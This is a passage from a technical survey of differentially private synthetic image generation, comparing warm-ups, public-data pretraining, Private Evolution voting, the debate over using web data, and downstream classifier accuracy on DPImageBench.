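The paper gives two different FIDs for Fashion-MNIST without a warm-up. If 28.8 is correct, the warm-up barely helps there, and averages alone make the result slightly worse. On the other three collections, either kind of warm-up cuts FID by more than half, and using both is even better. The order matters less than having a warm-up at all. For example, learning frequency features before averages gave an FID of 37.7 on Camelyon. In most cases, learning from both at once was worse than learning from them in either order.

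### Splitting the budget

All three stages of FETA-Pro use the private pictures, so they share one privacy budget. Gong and colleagues track it with Rényi differential privacy, an accounting method that adds up the privacy losses of successive stages, which lets them calculate each stage's share. For MNIST at ε = 1, the best split gave 0.3% of the budget to the averages, 2.9% to the frequency features and 96.8% to DP-SGD. Classifiers trained on the resulting pictures reached 97.3% accuracy.

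The warm-up needs so little of the privacy budget because each measurement is an average over thousands of pictures. A larger share makes the averages less noisy but adds no detail, and it leaves less for DP-SGD. When Gong and colleagues gave the averages 81% of the budget and DP-SGD 13%, accuracy fell to 93.5%. They list DP-SGD noise of 152 times the clipping length for that split but only 16.7 times for a nearly identical one, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

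The choice of split changed accuracy by up to 6.6 percentage points on MNIST and 9.7 on Fashion-MNIST. Finding a good split takes many trial runs on the private pictures, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count the privacy loss from those runs. An owner would have to either count the trials toward ε or choose a split in advance, such as one that worked on a similar public collection.

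Even with a warm-up, most of the learning happens through noisy gradients, so a larger budget still helps. On CelebA pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, FETA-Pro's FID was 48.0 at ε = 1, 20.0 at ε = 10 and 7.0 without noise. At ε = 10, the FID rose to 72.7 at 64 by 64 pixels and 146.3 at 128 by 128. The accuracy of classifiers trained on the generated faces to tell men from women fell from 95.2% to 90.4% and then to 73.4%. Larger pictures contain more detail to learn, but the privacy budget limits the number of training steps. Chest X-rays are usually much larger than 128 by 128 pixels, so a hospital with no suitable public pictures would probably have to shrink its scans greatly before training such a generator.

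## How much can models trained on public images help?

A generator trained from scratch on a private collection must use the same privacy budget to learn both what photographs look like in general and what is particular to that collection. A generator pretrained on public images can produce edges, textures and objects before it is given any private images. The collection's owner can then fine-tune it with DP-SGD, or leave it unchanged and use the private images only to choose among its outputs.

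### Fine-tuning a pretrained generator

In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023), Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues trained a diffusion model on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD. Later papers call this method PDP-Diffusion. The model had more than 80 million parameters, 45 times as many as the one Dockhorn and colleagues trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 it reached an FID of 9.8, compared with 97.7 for Dockhorn and colleagues' model and 26.8 for the best earlier method, which also used ImageNet.

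Two changes to the training helped. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used up to 128 versions of each picture per step, combining the different noise levels of DPDM with the crops and flips that De and colleagues had used for classifiers. They also did more of the private training at medium noise, where the model determines what the picture will show. Less was needed at other levels because the skills involved carry over from ImageNet: at low noise the model only has to clean up a nearly finished picture, and at very high noise it only has to produce something vaguely like a photograph.

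### Choosing which public images to use

Li, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *PRIVIMAGE*, argue that most of ImageNet is a distraction. Their method uses a little of the budget to find out which public images resemble the private ones:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.
2. Run it on every private picture and add 1 to the counts of the picture's k₁ most likely categories.
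3. Add Gaussian noise to all the counts. One picture changes k₁ counts by 1 each, so the ℓ2 sensitivity is √k₁.
4. Keep the categories with the highest noisy counts, and pretrain a generator only on public images from these.
5. Fine-tune the generator on the private pictures with DP-SGD.

If the private collection has labels, the program runs the query separately for each label. For a set of horses, the classifier might mostly predict "zebra", and the generator would then first learn from zebras labelled as horses. If the noise favours a bird category, the generator first learns from birds labelled as horses.

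The table shows FID for three methods that Li and colleagues ran with equally small diffusion models.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | CelebA (64 × 64), ε = 1 | CelebA (64 × 64), ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public images (DPDM) | 340 | 304 | 243 | 115 |
| All of ImageNet (PDP-Diffusion) | 87.5 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 51.6 |
| Selected ImageNet categories (PrivImage) | 29.8 | 27.6 | 71.4 | 49.3 |

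Selection cuts FID by more than half on CIFAR-10 but by only a few points on CelebA. The gain on CelebA is probably small because ImageNet has few categories about people, so the query finds few relevant images when the private images are faces.

The comparison favors PrivImage less than it appears to. PDP-Diffusion has an FID of 66.8 here but 9.8 in its own paper, which used a far larger model. FID also depends on the number of generated images, and Li and colleagues used 5,000, so scores from different papers are not exactly comparable. Still, selection seems mainly to help small models get good results. Li and colleagues report that PrivImage needs about half the memory and computing time of PDP-Diffusion. They say it selects 1% of ImageNet, though one of their tables lists 64,000 images, which is 5%.

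### Training only part of the model

Public generators such as Stable Diffusion have about a billion parameters, and DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes DP-LoRA, which trains far fewer. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + A·B,

where A has r columns, B has r rows and r is small. A matrix of 1,280 by 1,280 has about 1.6 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together have 10,240. At the same ε, the noise on each trained number stays the same, but its total length over the matrix is nearly 13 times shorter. DP-LoRA also works on compressed versions of the pictures, as Stable Diffusion does.

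As is usual in ordinary fine-tuning, DP-LoRA corrects all the matrices in the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate regions of the picture to one another and to the text prompt. *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) found that this can make the model much worse. On CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion had an FID of 38.2 before any fine-tuning and 384.3 after DP-LoRA at ε = 10. The same fine-tuning without noise or clipping gave 12.9. The larger privacy budget did not help, since the FID at ε = 1 was 366.0.

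Much of the damage came from one attention block in the middle of the network. Gradients there are weak, so the noise drowns them, and small changes to the block have large effects on the pictures. When Gong and colleagues left it out, the FID fell to 31.3. An owner who finds such blocks by trial and error has to spend budget on the trials, so DP-SAPF looks for them with a single private measurement:

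1. Pass every private picture through the unchanged model and compute its gradient for all the attention matrices, of which Stable Diffusion has 96.
2. Shorten each picture's gradient to a maximum length, average the gradients over the collection and add Gaussian noise.
3. Keep the matrices with the largest noisy gradients, usually between 20% and 50% of them.
4. Fine-tune only these, with LoRA and DP-SGD.

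At ε = 10, the measurement takes 0.17% of the privacy budget. At ε = 1, it takes 12.9% with the default noise, but Gong and colleagues found that five times as much noise cut this to 0.42% without making the images worse. DP-SAPF reached an FID of 26.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with 146.3 when the matrices were chosen at random. When the program kept 70% of the matrices, the model became unstable again.

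DP-SAPF's advantage is that it makes the choice automatically. Gong and colleagues tested DP-LoRA restricted by hand to the "query" matrices that link the picture to the prompt. This version scored 25.4 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than DP-SAPF, but was clearly worse on face pictures. The original DP-LoRA paper pretrained its own generator, so the collapse may be partly due to using Stable Diffusion or similar models.

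### Letting the private images vote

Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, leave the generator untouched. Their method, Private Evolution, needs a generator that can make new pictures and can make variations of a given picture. It works in rounds:

1. The generator makes a set of pictures, the proposals.
2. A public network turns every proposal and every private picture into a list of features. Each private picture votes for the proposal with the nearest features.
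3. The program adds Gaussian noise to every vote count and discards proposals whose count falls below a threshold.
4. It draws winners at random, in proportion to the noisy counts.
5. The generator makes variations of the winners, which become the next set of proposals.

The comparison uses features because pixels measure similarity poorly. Moving a dog slightly to the left changes many pixels but barely changes the features. Lin and colleagues also compare each private image with the average features of several variations of each proposal, since the variations are what will go into the next round.

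Adding or removing a private picture changes one count by 1, so the sensitivity of a round is one vote. This is true for both a 28-by-28-pixel digit and a 20-megapixel X-ray, because a picture affects the release only through its vote. Under the replacement convention, two counts can change by 1 each, so the sensitivity is √2. A patient with four X-rays casts four votes, which could all go to one proposal. A hospital could protect whole patients at the same noise level by giving each patient one vote in total, so that each of this patient's X-rays casts a quarter of a vote.

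Suppose a hospital has 2,000 private images and 100 proposals. It runs ten rounds, adding noise with a standard deviation of σ = 10 to each proposal's count in every round. According to Lin and colleagues, T rounds with noise σ give the same guarantee as one round with noise σ/√T, which here is 10/√10, or about 3.2. At δ = 10⁻⁴, one round alone has ε of about 0.28, and all ten together have ε of about 1.0.

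This table shows one way the 2,000 votes might be distributed. The last column gives the chance that a proposal's noisy count reaches a threshold of 20.

| Number of proposals | Votes for each | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 16% |
| 65 | 0 | 2% |

Noise of 10 barely affects a proposal with 300 votes. Of the 65 proposals without votes, one or two pass the threshold by chance. Without the threshold, about half of them would have a positive count and could be drawn as winners. The threshold also removes many proposals with a few real votes. With 1,000 proposals, the average would be two votes, and only proposals with many times the average would stand out. The same noise would barely affect a collection of 200,000 images.

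If the pictures have labels, the program runs a separate vote for each label. Each picture counts in only one vote, so ε does not grow. The guarantee covers the proposals from every round, so the owner can send the winners to an outside company that runs the generator. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the owner need not trust that company, because it never receives a private picture. After the last round, the owner can ask for more variations of the final set without any further loss of privacy.

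Lin and colleagues reached an FID of 7.87 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.67 with a generator trained on ImageNet. They say PDP-Diffusion needs ε = 32 to match that. They also tried Stable Diffusion on two sets of 100 photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, each set showing one of their cats, and report that the results captured the cats' main characteristics. A set that small would be very difficult for DP-SGD, which needs many pictures to spread the noise over.

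Private Evolution depends heavily on its generator, because it can only pick from what the generator makes. When Li and colleagues tested it with the smaller generator from their other experiments, its FID on CIFAR-10 was 31.2 at ε = 1, slightly worse than PrivImage's 29.8. It also takes much more computing time than some alternatives. For CIFAR-10 with Stable Diffusion, Gong and colleagues measured 43.5 hours for Private Evolution and about 6 hours for DP-SAPF, both including generation of the final images.

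### Why votes can lose a minority

Theory long suggested that Private Evolution should hardly work. Researchers measure its error as the average distance the synthetic images would have to move to match the private ones. In the worst case, halving this error takes about 2^d times as many records when each record is described by d numbers, or about 2^128 times as many for feature lists of 128 numbers.

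*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, September 2026) offers an explanation. The error depends on the number of directions in which a generator's variations spread, which can be much smaller than d. This number was about 15 for the text generators tested in the paper. For images, the paper cites a figure of about 150 from Lin and colleagues. If that is the right number to use in the bound, halving the error would still take an impossible amount of data, so the theorem may explain the method's success with text better than its success with images.

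The theorem also requires the generator to produce variations that are closer to the private data than the current proposal. McMillan and colleagues construct a case in which it does not. The generator's pictures lie along a winding path in feature space, and the path leads away from the private pictures before it comes closer. Every variation of the current proposal is then further from the private pictures in straight-line distance, so the votes stay with the current proposal and the search stalls. This might happen at a hospital if the generator can vary the brightness and framing of an X-ray but not the signs of disease.

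To study selection, they treat the private pictures as clusters of similar pictures with wide gaps between them, and the proposals as attempts to cover every cluster. The method can fail even in this simple case. Suppose 70% of the private pictures belong to one cluster and 30% to another, and the owner wants three synthetic pictures. The proposals start with the best possible split, two in the large cluster and one in the small one. The generator makes two variations of each. The four variations in the large cluster share 70% of the votes, or 17.5% each, and the two in the small cluster get 15% each. A later version of Private Evolution, designed for text, keeps the proposals with the most votes, so even without noise it would keep three from the large cluster and none from the small one.

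Lin and colleagues' original version draws winners at random, which only delays the loss of the small cluster. In each round, all three draws land in the large cluster with a probability of 0.7³, or 34%, so the small cluster has about a 1.5% chance of surviving ten rounds. Once it has no proposals left, its pictures vote for the nearest proposal in the large cluster, and variations may never produce images in the small cluster again.

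The same arithmetic applies to larger sets, such as the hospital's 2,000 scans, of which 20 might show a rare condition. With 100 draws per round, no draw picks a proposal those 20 scans voted for in 37% of rounds, even before noise is added. Holding a separate vote for each label prevents this if the condition has its own label. But the 20 scans can give one proposal at most 20 votes, and fewer if they disagree, while the noise is 10. A subgroup without its own label, such as patients with an unusual body shape, does not get this protection.

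McMillan and colleagues propose a different selection step, called GAPE. It discards proposals with too few noisy votes, then looks for the set of winners that minimizes the total distance from the votes to their nearest winners. If all three winners were in the large cluster, 30% of the votes would be far from any winner, so replacing one winner with a proposal from the small cluster would reduce the total distance. They prove that GAPE finds every cluster whose size is at least roughly the square root of the number of private records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

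The proof assumes that the clusters are at least 200 times as far apart as they are wide, and that each cluster has one of the first proposals fairly close to it. Real image collections are unlikely to separate so cleanly, and the second assumption fails if the generator never draws a rare condition. In experiments on medical abstracts and Reddit conversations, GAPE did about as well as the version that keeps the top proposals, and covered more of the real texts at large ε. Nobody appears to have tested it on images yet.

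### When the public images are too different

Gong and colleagues benchmarked twelve methods and found that pretraining on public images does not always help. The gain depended on how similar the public and private images were, and it was larger when the generator also learned the public images' category labels.

The DP-SAPF paper shows how much the similarity between public and private images matters. Gong and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion and compared four image collections, including OCTMNIST, a set of retinal cross-section scans. The table shows FID, with ε = 10 for results that used private images.

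| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | Retinal scans | Tissue (Camelyon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, unchanged | 38.2 | 110.0 | 239.3 | 406.5 |
| DP-LoRA | 384.3 | 447.7 | 347.0 | 437.1 |
| Private Evolution | 10.9 | 40.4 | 104.2 | 55.9 |
| DP-SAPF | 26.6 | 23.6 | 77.9 | 145.0 |
| DP-SAPF without privacy | 21.4 | 19.2 | 71.8 | 118.0 |

On the retinal scans, removing the privacy noise improves DP-SAPF's FID by only about six points, leaving it more than three times as high as on CIFAR-10. The mismatch between web images and retinas harms the results far more than the noise does, so a larger privacy budget would barely help.

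Private Evolution has the lowest FID on the tissue images, but its pictures may still be of little use. Classifiers trained on its retinal scans got about 26% right, with four categories to choose from. Each private scan votes for the nearest proposal, even if that is a blurry grey photograph with no sign of the disease. Lin and colleagues also found that, on the tissue images, classifiers trained on Private Evolution's pictures did clearly worse than those trained on PDP-Diffusion's. They conclude that fine-tuning is the better choice when the private collection is large and no similar public model exists. Handwritten digits and aerial photographs are probably hard for Private Evolution too, because a generator trained on everyday photographs will rarely propose either.

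A public generator closer to the private images can help one method and hurt another. When Gong and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a version that its developer had adapted to medical images, Private Evolution's FID on the retinal scans improved from 104.2 to 39.5, but DP-SAPF's worsened from 77.9 to 99.1. For cases where no suitable model exists, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and Wang, 2025) replaces the generator with a simulator, such as a computer-graphics program, which can also make pictures and vary them.

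In *RPGen*, Wang, Peng and colleagues try to make a diffusion model robust to the noise that DP-SGD adds. Like PrivImage, their method privately counts which ImageNet categories the private pictures resemble, and keeps the top 50 of the 1,000. It then pretrains the model on public images from those categories. At each step, it searches for the small change to the model's parameters that would most increase the loss, computes the gradient with that change in place, and applies the resulting update to the original parameters. The pretrained model should then still work when DP-SGD's noise shifts its parameters. Pretraining uses only public images, so it uses none of the privacy budget. It helps only if the robustness carries over to the private pictures, which is why Wang and colleagues select similar public images first.

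The selection uses very little of the privacy budget. For CIFAR-10, the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 484, which on its own gives ε of at most about 0.005. With that much noise, about 50 of 1,000 empty categories would reach a count of 800 by chance, so the method can reliably find only categories with well over 800 private pictures. It should find CIFAR-10's horses easily, because ImageNet has very few horse categories, but it may miss many of the dog breeds, because the classifier will spread the dog pictures over more than 100 of them.

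Wang and colleagues report an FID about 20% lower on average than that of the best earlier method across ε of 1, 5 and 10. Pretraining on all of ImageNet gave an FID nearly twice as high as pretraining on a selected 5% of it. However, they tested only CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Selection cannot find similar public images where none exist, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on retinal scans.

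### Is public data really public?

All these methods guarantee privacy for the private pictures but not for the public ones. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling the result private. People who put photographs online for one purpose, such as a professional homepage or sharing memories with friends, have not necessarily agreed to every other use. Some images were never posted deliberately, such as those from the many security cameras that stream openly because nobody set them up properly. Large web collections also contain material that should not be there. ImageNet includes pictures of children and nudity, and the makers of TinyImages, from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

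Their main example comes from text. A company fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. When a man named Peter W. types his name, the model adds his phone number, which GPT-2 had memorised from a web page. The company can truthfully say it kept its promise, because the number was not in the data it protected. Tramèr and colleagues think few people would accept this answer, and that such cases could damage trust in differential privacy where it does cover everyone, as in a census.

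Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even when someone else first put the number online, because it can spread scattered details to people who would never have found them. They compare this with doxing, which harms people even when every detail was already public. Pictures carry the same risk. Private Evolution publishes a generator's pictures directly, so a photograph that the generator has memorised could receive votes and end up in the release.

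Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the published results show much progress. ImageNet includes all ten CIFAR-10 categories, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise a cat before it sees the "private" cats. OpenAI's CLIP model classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on it, which amounts to ε = 0. In the most extreme case, researchers treated ImageNet as private, although any researcher can download it, and treated Google's internal JFT collection as public.

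They describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data covers the sensitive tasks that matter, and a little fine-tuning is enough. In "Privacyland", it does not, and public models help little with medical scans. As evidence for Privacyland, they cite a model pretrained on web images that got 59.6% right on a two-category set of tissue images, where guessing would get 50%. In a later version, they acknowledge that Berrada and colleagues' good results on chest X-rays support Transfermania, but note that the study did not compare them with a model trained from scratch.

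Mokhtari and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, have since made that comparison. At ε = 1, pretraining on ImageNet raised the AUC by less than two points on chest X-rays and by about 14 points on retinal photographs, so the benefit varies even within medicine. They also warn that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out using large web collections.

Those who use public data mostly accept the formal point but dispute who is responsible for breaches of the generator's training data. Lin and colleagues write that protecting that data is "a different goal", and that any breach is the fault of whoever leaked the data or trained the model without permission. They advise owners to make sure that their private pictures were not in the generator's training data. Companies rarely disclose that data, so the safest choice is a collection that has never left its owner, such as a hospital's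 unreleased records. Lin and colleagues used photographs of their own cats for this reason.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test pictures may also be in Stable Diffusion's training data, and they compare methods only when they start from the same public model. This makes the ranking fair, but it does not protect a person whose picture is in both sets.

Private Evolution does address a third complaint from Tramèr and colleagues, that the best public models are too large to run on people's own devices, so owners have to upload their pictures to a cloud service. To address their complaint about the web images themselves, Tramèr and colleagues suggest training public models only on pictures whose subjects have agreed, or training those models with differential privacy too. Training with differential privacy lowered AUC by about five points in the X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh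 and colleagues.

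## How accurate are classifiers trained on private synthetic images?

A hospital that publishes synthetic X-rays wants others to be able to train a working diagnostic program on them. Researchers test this by training a classifier on the synthetic images alone and counting how many real images it labels correctly. They call the result downstream accuracy and compare it with the accuracy of the same classifier trained on the real images.

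FID is a poor substitute for measuring classifier accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 10, Gong and colleagues measured an FID of 45.3 for Private Evolution and 99.1 for DP-LDM, which privately fine-tunes part of a generator that works on compressed images. Lower FID is better, but classifiers trained on Private Evolution's digits recognised only 32.7% of real digits, against 95.5% for DP-LDM's. Gong and colleagues suggest that methods like DP-LDM keep the shapes that distinguish digits but lose texture and fine detail. DP-LDM's FID also depended on image size, falling to 13.4 when it generated digits of 32 by 32 pixels instead of 28 by 28.

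### Twelve generators on seven collections

Gong and colleagues built DPImageBench because earlier papers had used different networks, public data and ways of scoring. The full paper covers twelve methods, though the abstract for the CCS 2025 security conference counts eleven. They ran each method on seven datasets that they treated as private and had it generate 60,000 labelled images. Most generators had about 3.8 million parameters, though Private Evolution used a far larger one. Methods that need public data used ImageNet. Images larger than 32 by 32 pixels were shrunk to that size. For CIFAR-10, δ was about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

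The table shows the highest accuracy (in %) that any method reached on real test images, with the method's name. EuroSAT consists of satellite images of land, such as forests and rivers. The CelebA task is to tell men from women. DP-Kernel trains a generator using a noisy measure of how far its images are from the real ones.

| Collection (categories) | No public images, ε = 1 | No public images, ε = 10 | Public images, ε = 1 | Public images, ε = 10 | Trained on real pictures |
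|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 95.6, DP-FETA | 98.1, DP-FETA | 94.5, PDP-Diffusion | 97.8, PrivImage | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 81.7, DP-FETA | 87.3, DP-FETA | 79.9, PrivImage | 87.1, PrivImage | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 35.1, DP-FETA | 43.3, DP-FETA | 74.5, PrivImage | 78.4, PrivImage | about 94 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 6.0, DP-Kernel | 8.1, DP-FETA | 15.4, Private Evolution | 33.2, DP-LoRA | 74.6 |
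| EuroSAT (10) | 58.0, DP-FETA | 75.0, DP-FETA | 70.7, DP-LoRA | 83.6, DP-LoRA | 97.5 |
| CelebA (2) | 83.0, DP-Kernel | 94.2, DP-FETA | 90.8, PrivImage | 94.0, PDP-Diffusion | 97.7 |
| Camelyon (2) | 83.2, DP-GAN | 82.9, DP-FETA | 85.2, PDP-Diffusion | 87.0, DP-LoRA | 87.7 |

A data owner would probably get lower accuracy than the table shows, because it lists the best method for each dataset, chosen after testing. PrivImage leads on CIFAR-10 but reaches only 15.8% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 10, less than half of DP-LoRA's accuracy. At ε = 1, DP-LoRA leads on EuroSAT but trails PrivImage by 16 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST.

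Newer methods have improved some of these figures. FETA-Pro, by Gong, Li and colleagues, gave higher accuracy on all five datasets tested than earlier methods that use no public images. At ε = 10, it reached 98.6% on MNIST, 88.1% on Fashion-MNIST, 47.0% on CIFAR-10, 95.2% on CelebA and 84.3% on Camelyon. The paper lists larger training sets for CelebA and Camelyon than DPImageBench does, yet its scores for the older methods are identical to DPImageBench's, so either the listed sizes are wrong or the comparison is slightly unfair. Wang and colleagues report that, with ImageNet as public data, RPGen's images give 5.45% higher accuracy on average than earlier methods on CelebA and CIFAR-10.

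### What makes a collection easy

Accuracy is high on datasets with few classes partly because guessing already does well. On CelebA, classifiers trained on GS-WGAN's images reached 61.4% accuracy at ε = 1 and 61.5% at ε = 10, which is probably what a classifier would get by labeling every face female. An accuracy of 94% is therefore less impressive on CelebA than on MNIST, where guessing gets 10%.

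With more categories, the generator also has fewer private pictures of each one to learn from in a batch. DP-SGD adds the same noise to a batch of 4,096 pictures whether they show two categories or 100. On average, a batch that size has about 2,000 pictures of each Camelyon category, 410 of each CIFAR-10 category and 41 of each CIFAR-100 category. The whole CIFAR-100 training set has only 450 pictures per category.

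Accuracy is also higher when the pictures within a category look alike. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have the same number of categories and similar numbers of pictures, but CIFAR-10's cats vary far more in colour, pose and background than MNIST's centred grey digits. Without public images, the best accuracy at ε = 10 is 98.1% on MNIST and 43.3% on CIFAR-10.

Public images can supply much of that variety if they resemble the private ones, which explains the gain of 35 points on CIFAR-10. For PDP-Diffusion on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, Gong and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy after pretraining on all of ImageNet, 78.9% with only the 5% of categories closest to CIFAR-10, and 53.8% with a random 5%. Average accuracy across the methods they compared was 42.3% with pretraining on Places365, a collection of scenes, and 48.3% with ImageNet.

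On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, methods without public images did at least as well as those with them. At ε = 1, FETA-Pro also beat PDP-Diffusion, PrivImage and Private Evolution on both. When Gong, Li and colleagues pretrained FETA-Pro's diffusion model on ImageNet, its accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.3% to 95.3%, and they advise against combining the two. In DPImageBench, the simpler warm-up on average pictures also lowered the mean accuracy of eleven methods on Fashion-MNIST, from 76.8% to 75.6%, though it raised DP-Kernel's accuracy by eight points and lowered DP-GAN's by 15.

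On Camelyon, classifiers trained on private synthetic images scored 87.0%, against 87.7% for those trained on real images, but this small gap is weaker evidence for hospitals than it appears. Gong and colleagues shrank the tissue images from 64 by 64 pixels, and 87.7% is a modest score for real data. The best ordinary classifiers reach 95.7% on a version of the same collection, according to *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The privacy guarantees also mainly cover single images rather than people, according to Gong (2026) in *Towards High Quality DP Image Synthesis*. Each image is a small piece of a large scan, so one patient contributes many of them.

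### Choosing the classifier on the test pictures

A classifier's accuracy on real images can rise and then fall during training, so researchers save copies along the way and keep one. Gong and colleagues found that in evaluations of five of the twelve methods (Private Evolution, GS-WGAN, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA and PrivImage), researchers kept the copy that scored highest on the private test set and reported that score.

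Reporting only the best-scoring of several copies of a classifier inflates the results. If 50 copies were all truly 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the luckiest would score nearly 81% on a test set of 10,000 pictures. A larger problem is that copies trained on synthetic pictures may vary widely in their accuracy on real ones, and someone who has only the synthetic pictures can't tell which copy is best.

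Choosing a classifier by its results on private test images breaks the privacy guarantee, because the choice uses those images without adding noise. If the owner publishes the chosen classifier, the people in the test images have no formal protection.

Gong and colleagues tried two corrections. One sets aside some synthetic pictures and keeps the copy that does best on them. This uses no private data, so it costs no privacy. The other uses real pictures that are in neither the training set nor the test set:

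1. Count how many of these validation pictures each copy labels correctly.
2. Add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to each count.
3. Keep the copy with the highest noisy count, and publish only that choice.

One picture can change every copy's count, so publishing 50 noisy counts would have a privacy loss of 50ε. Publishing only which copy has the highest noisy count has a privacy loss of ε under the add-or-remove convention, because an added picture can never lower a count. The noise hardly affects the choice, since at ε = 1 it moves a count by 1 on average and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 validation pictures. This loss does not add to the generator's ε, because each private picture is in either the training set or the validation set, never both.

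When classifiers were selected on synthetic validation images instead of the test set, average accuracy over the methods and datasets was 4.48 points lower at ε = 1 and 3.00 points lower at ε = 10. With noisy counts on real images, the drops were 1.33 and 1.12 points. Synthetic validation lowered DP-LoRA's 76.6% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 by 50.8 points and DP-Kernel's 47.9% on EuroSAT at ε = 10 by 24.9 points. Synthetic validation images share the flaws of the synthetic training images, so a classifier that learns those flaws appears to improve.

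The scores in the large table above rely on a selection step that uses noisy counts on real images. Someone who downloads a synthetic set can't run that step, so the larger drops better indicate the accuracy they would get, unless the data owner offers to run it for them.

The average drop of 1.33 points includes a good deal of random variation. Within a single training run, no selection rule can beat choosing the copy with the highest test score. Yet with noisy counts, accuracy was 5.6 points higher for DP-LoRA on MNIST at ε = 1 and 3.2 points higher for DP-MERF on CelebA. The two sets of scores must come from separate runs, and results probably vary by several points between runs, so differences such as 87.3% against 87.1% on Fashion-MNIST don't show which method is better.

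Accuracy also depends on the type of classifier. For DP-MERF on MNIST at ε = 1, Gong and colleagues got 80.3% with strong modern networks, while Harder and colleagues got an average of 65.2% across many kinds of classifier.

### How much of the loss comes from noise

A classifier trained on private synthetic images can lose accuracy because of the privacy noise or because generated images are worse training data than real ones. Gong, Li and colleagues separated these two effects by rerunning FETA-Pro without noise.

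| Collection | Real pictures | FETA-Pro, no noise | FETA-Pro, ε = 10 | FETA-Pro, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 91.0% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| CelebA | 97.7% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| Camelyon | 87.7% | 86.3% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

At ε = 10, noise lowers accuracy by 0.7, 2.9, 0.1 and 2.0 points, in the order of the rows. Compared with training on real pictures, the total loss averages 3.4 points, with 1.4 from noise and 1.9 from the switch to generated pictures. At ε = 1, the average loss from noise rises to 4.3 points and becomes the larger part of the total.

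The noiseless generator had only 3.8 million parameters, a size suited to private training. An owner who didn't need privacy would use a larger generator and train it for longer, so some of the accuracy loss attributed to synthetic images is probably an indirect effect of privacy. The experiment also omits CIFAR-10, where FETA-Pro's accuracy at ε = 10 is about 47 points lower than with real images. The 3.4-point average applies only to datasets that are easy to imitate.

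### A dataset costs more than one classifier

An owner who needs only a classifier can train it directly on the private pictures with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10 without public data, De and colleagues' classifier reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while classifiers trained on FETA-Pro's synthetic pictures reached 47.0% under the weaker guarantee of ε = 10. With ImageNet as public data, direct training reached 96.6% at ε = 8, and classifiers trained on PrivImage's synthetic pictures reached 78.4% at ε = 10.

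The comparison is somewhat unfair to the generators because De and colleagues tuned their network for this one dataset. Gong and colleagues mostly kept each method's default settings, used smaller batches, and trained on 45,000 images instead of 50,000. More effort would probably narrow the gap, but a bigger generator alone helps little. When Gong and colleagues enlarged PrivImage's generator from 3.8 to 44.2 million parameters, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 79.5%.

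Most of the gap probably arises because the two networks have to learn different things. A classifier needs only the features that separate ten categories, so it can ignore the grass behind a horse. A generator has to produce all 3,072 numbers of a colour picture, including the grass. DP-SGD limits each picture's gradient to the same maximum length for both networks. The generator's gradient has to cover everything in the picture, so the part that helps to tell a horse from a deer may be small compared with the noise that DP-SGD adds.

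Others can train any number of models on the synthetic images. Zhou and colleagues add that recipients can inspect the images for problems in the data and use any network without special software for private training. How much this helps depends on how many models people need. Suppose an owner of CIFAR-10 has a total of ε = 10 and wants ten classifiers for ten equally hard tasks. Under the simple composition rule, each could have ε = 1, at which direct training has reached about 60% accuracy without public data. That is still better than the 47% from a synthetic set, although each classifier would also need a smaller δ, which lowers accuracy slightly. For a dataset like this, publishing synthetic images makes sense mainly when the owner can't foresee how people will want to use them.

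### Synthetic codes instead of pictures

Zhou and colleagues found a case where synthetic data did as well as direct training. Their method publishes artificial codes instead of artificial pictures:

1. CLIP turns each private picture into a code of 768 numbers.
2. For each category, a private clustering program finds groups of similar codes.
3. The program measures the size of each group, its average code and its spread along each of the 768 numbers, all with noise.
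4. It draws new codes at random from bell curves with these averages and spreads.

A small two-layer network trained on the artificial codes can then classify real pictures from their codes. A decoder based on Stable Diffusion can also turn the artificial codes into 768 × 768-pixel pictures, on which Zhou and colleagues trained a 50-layer network. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, beside the figures they list for direct private fine-tuning.

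| ε | Direct private fine-tuning | Synthetic codes | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 96.6% | 89.7% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
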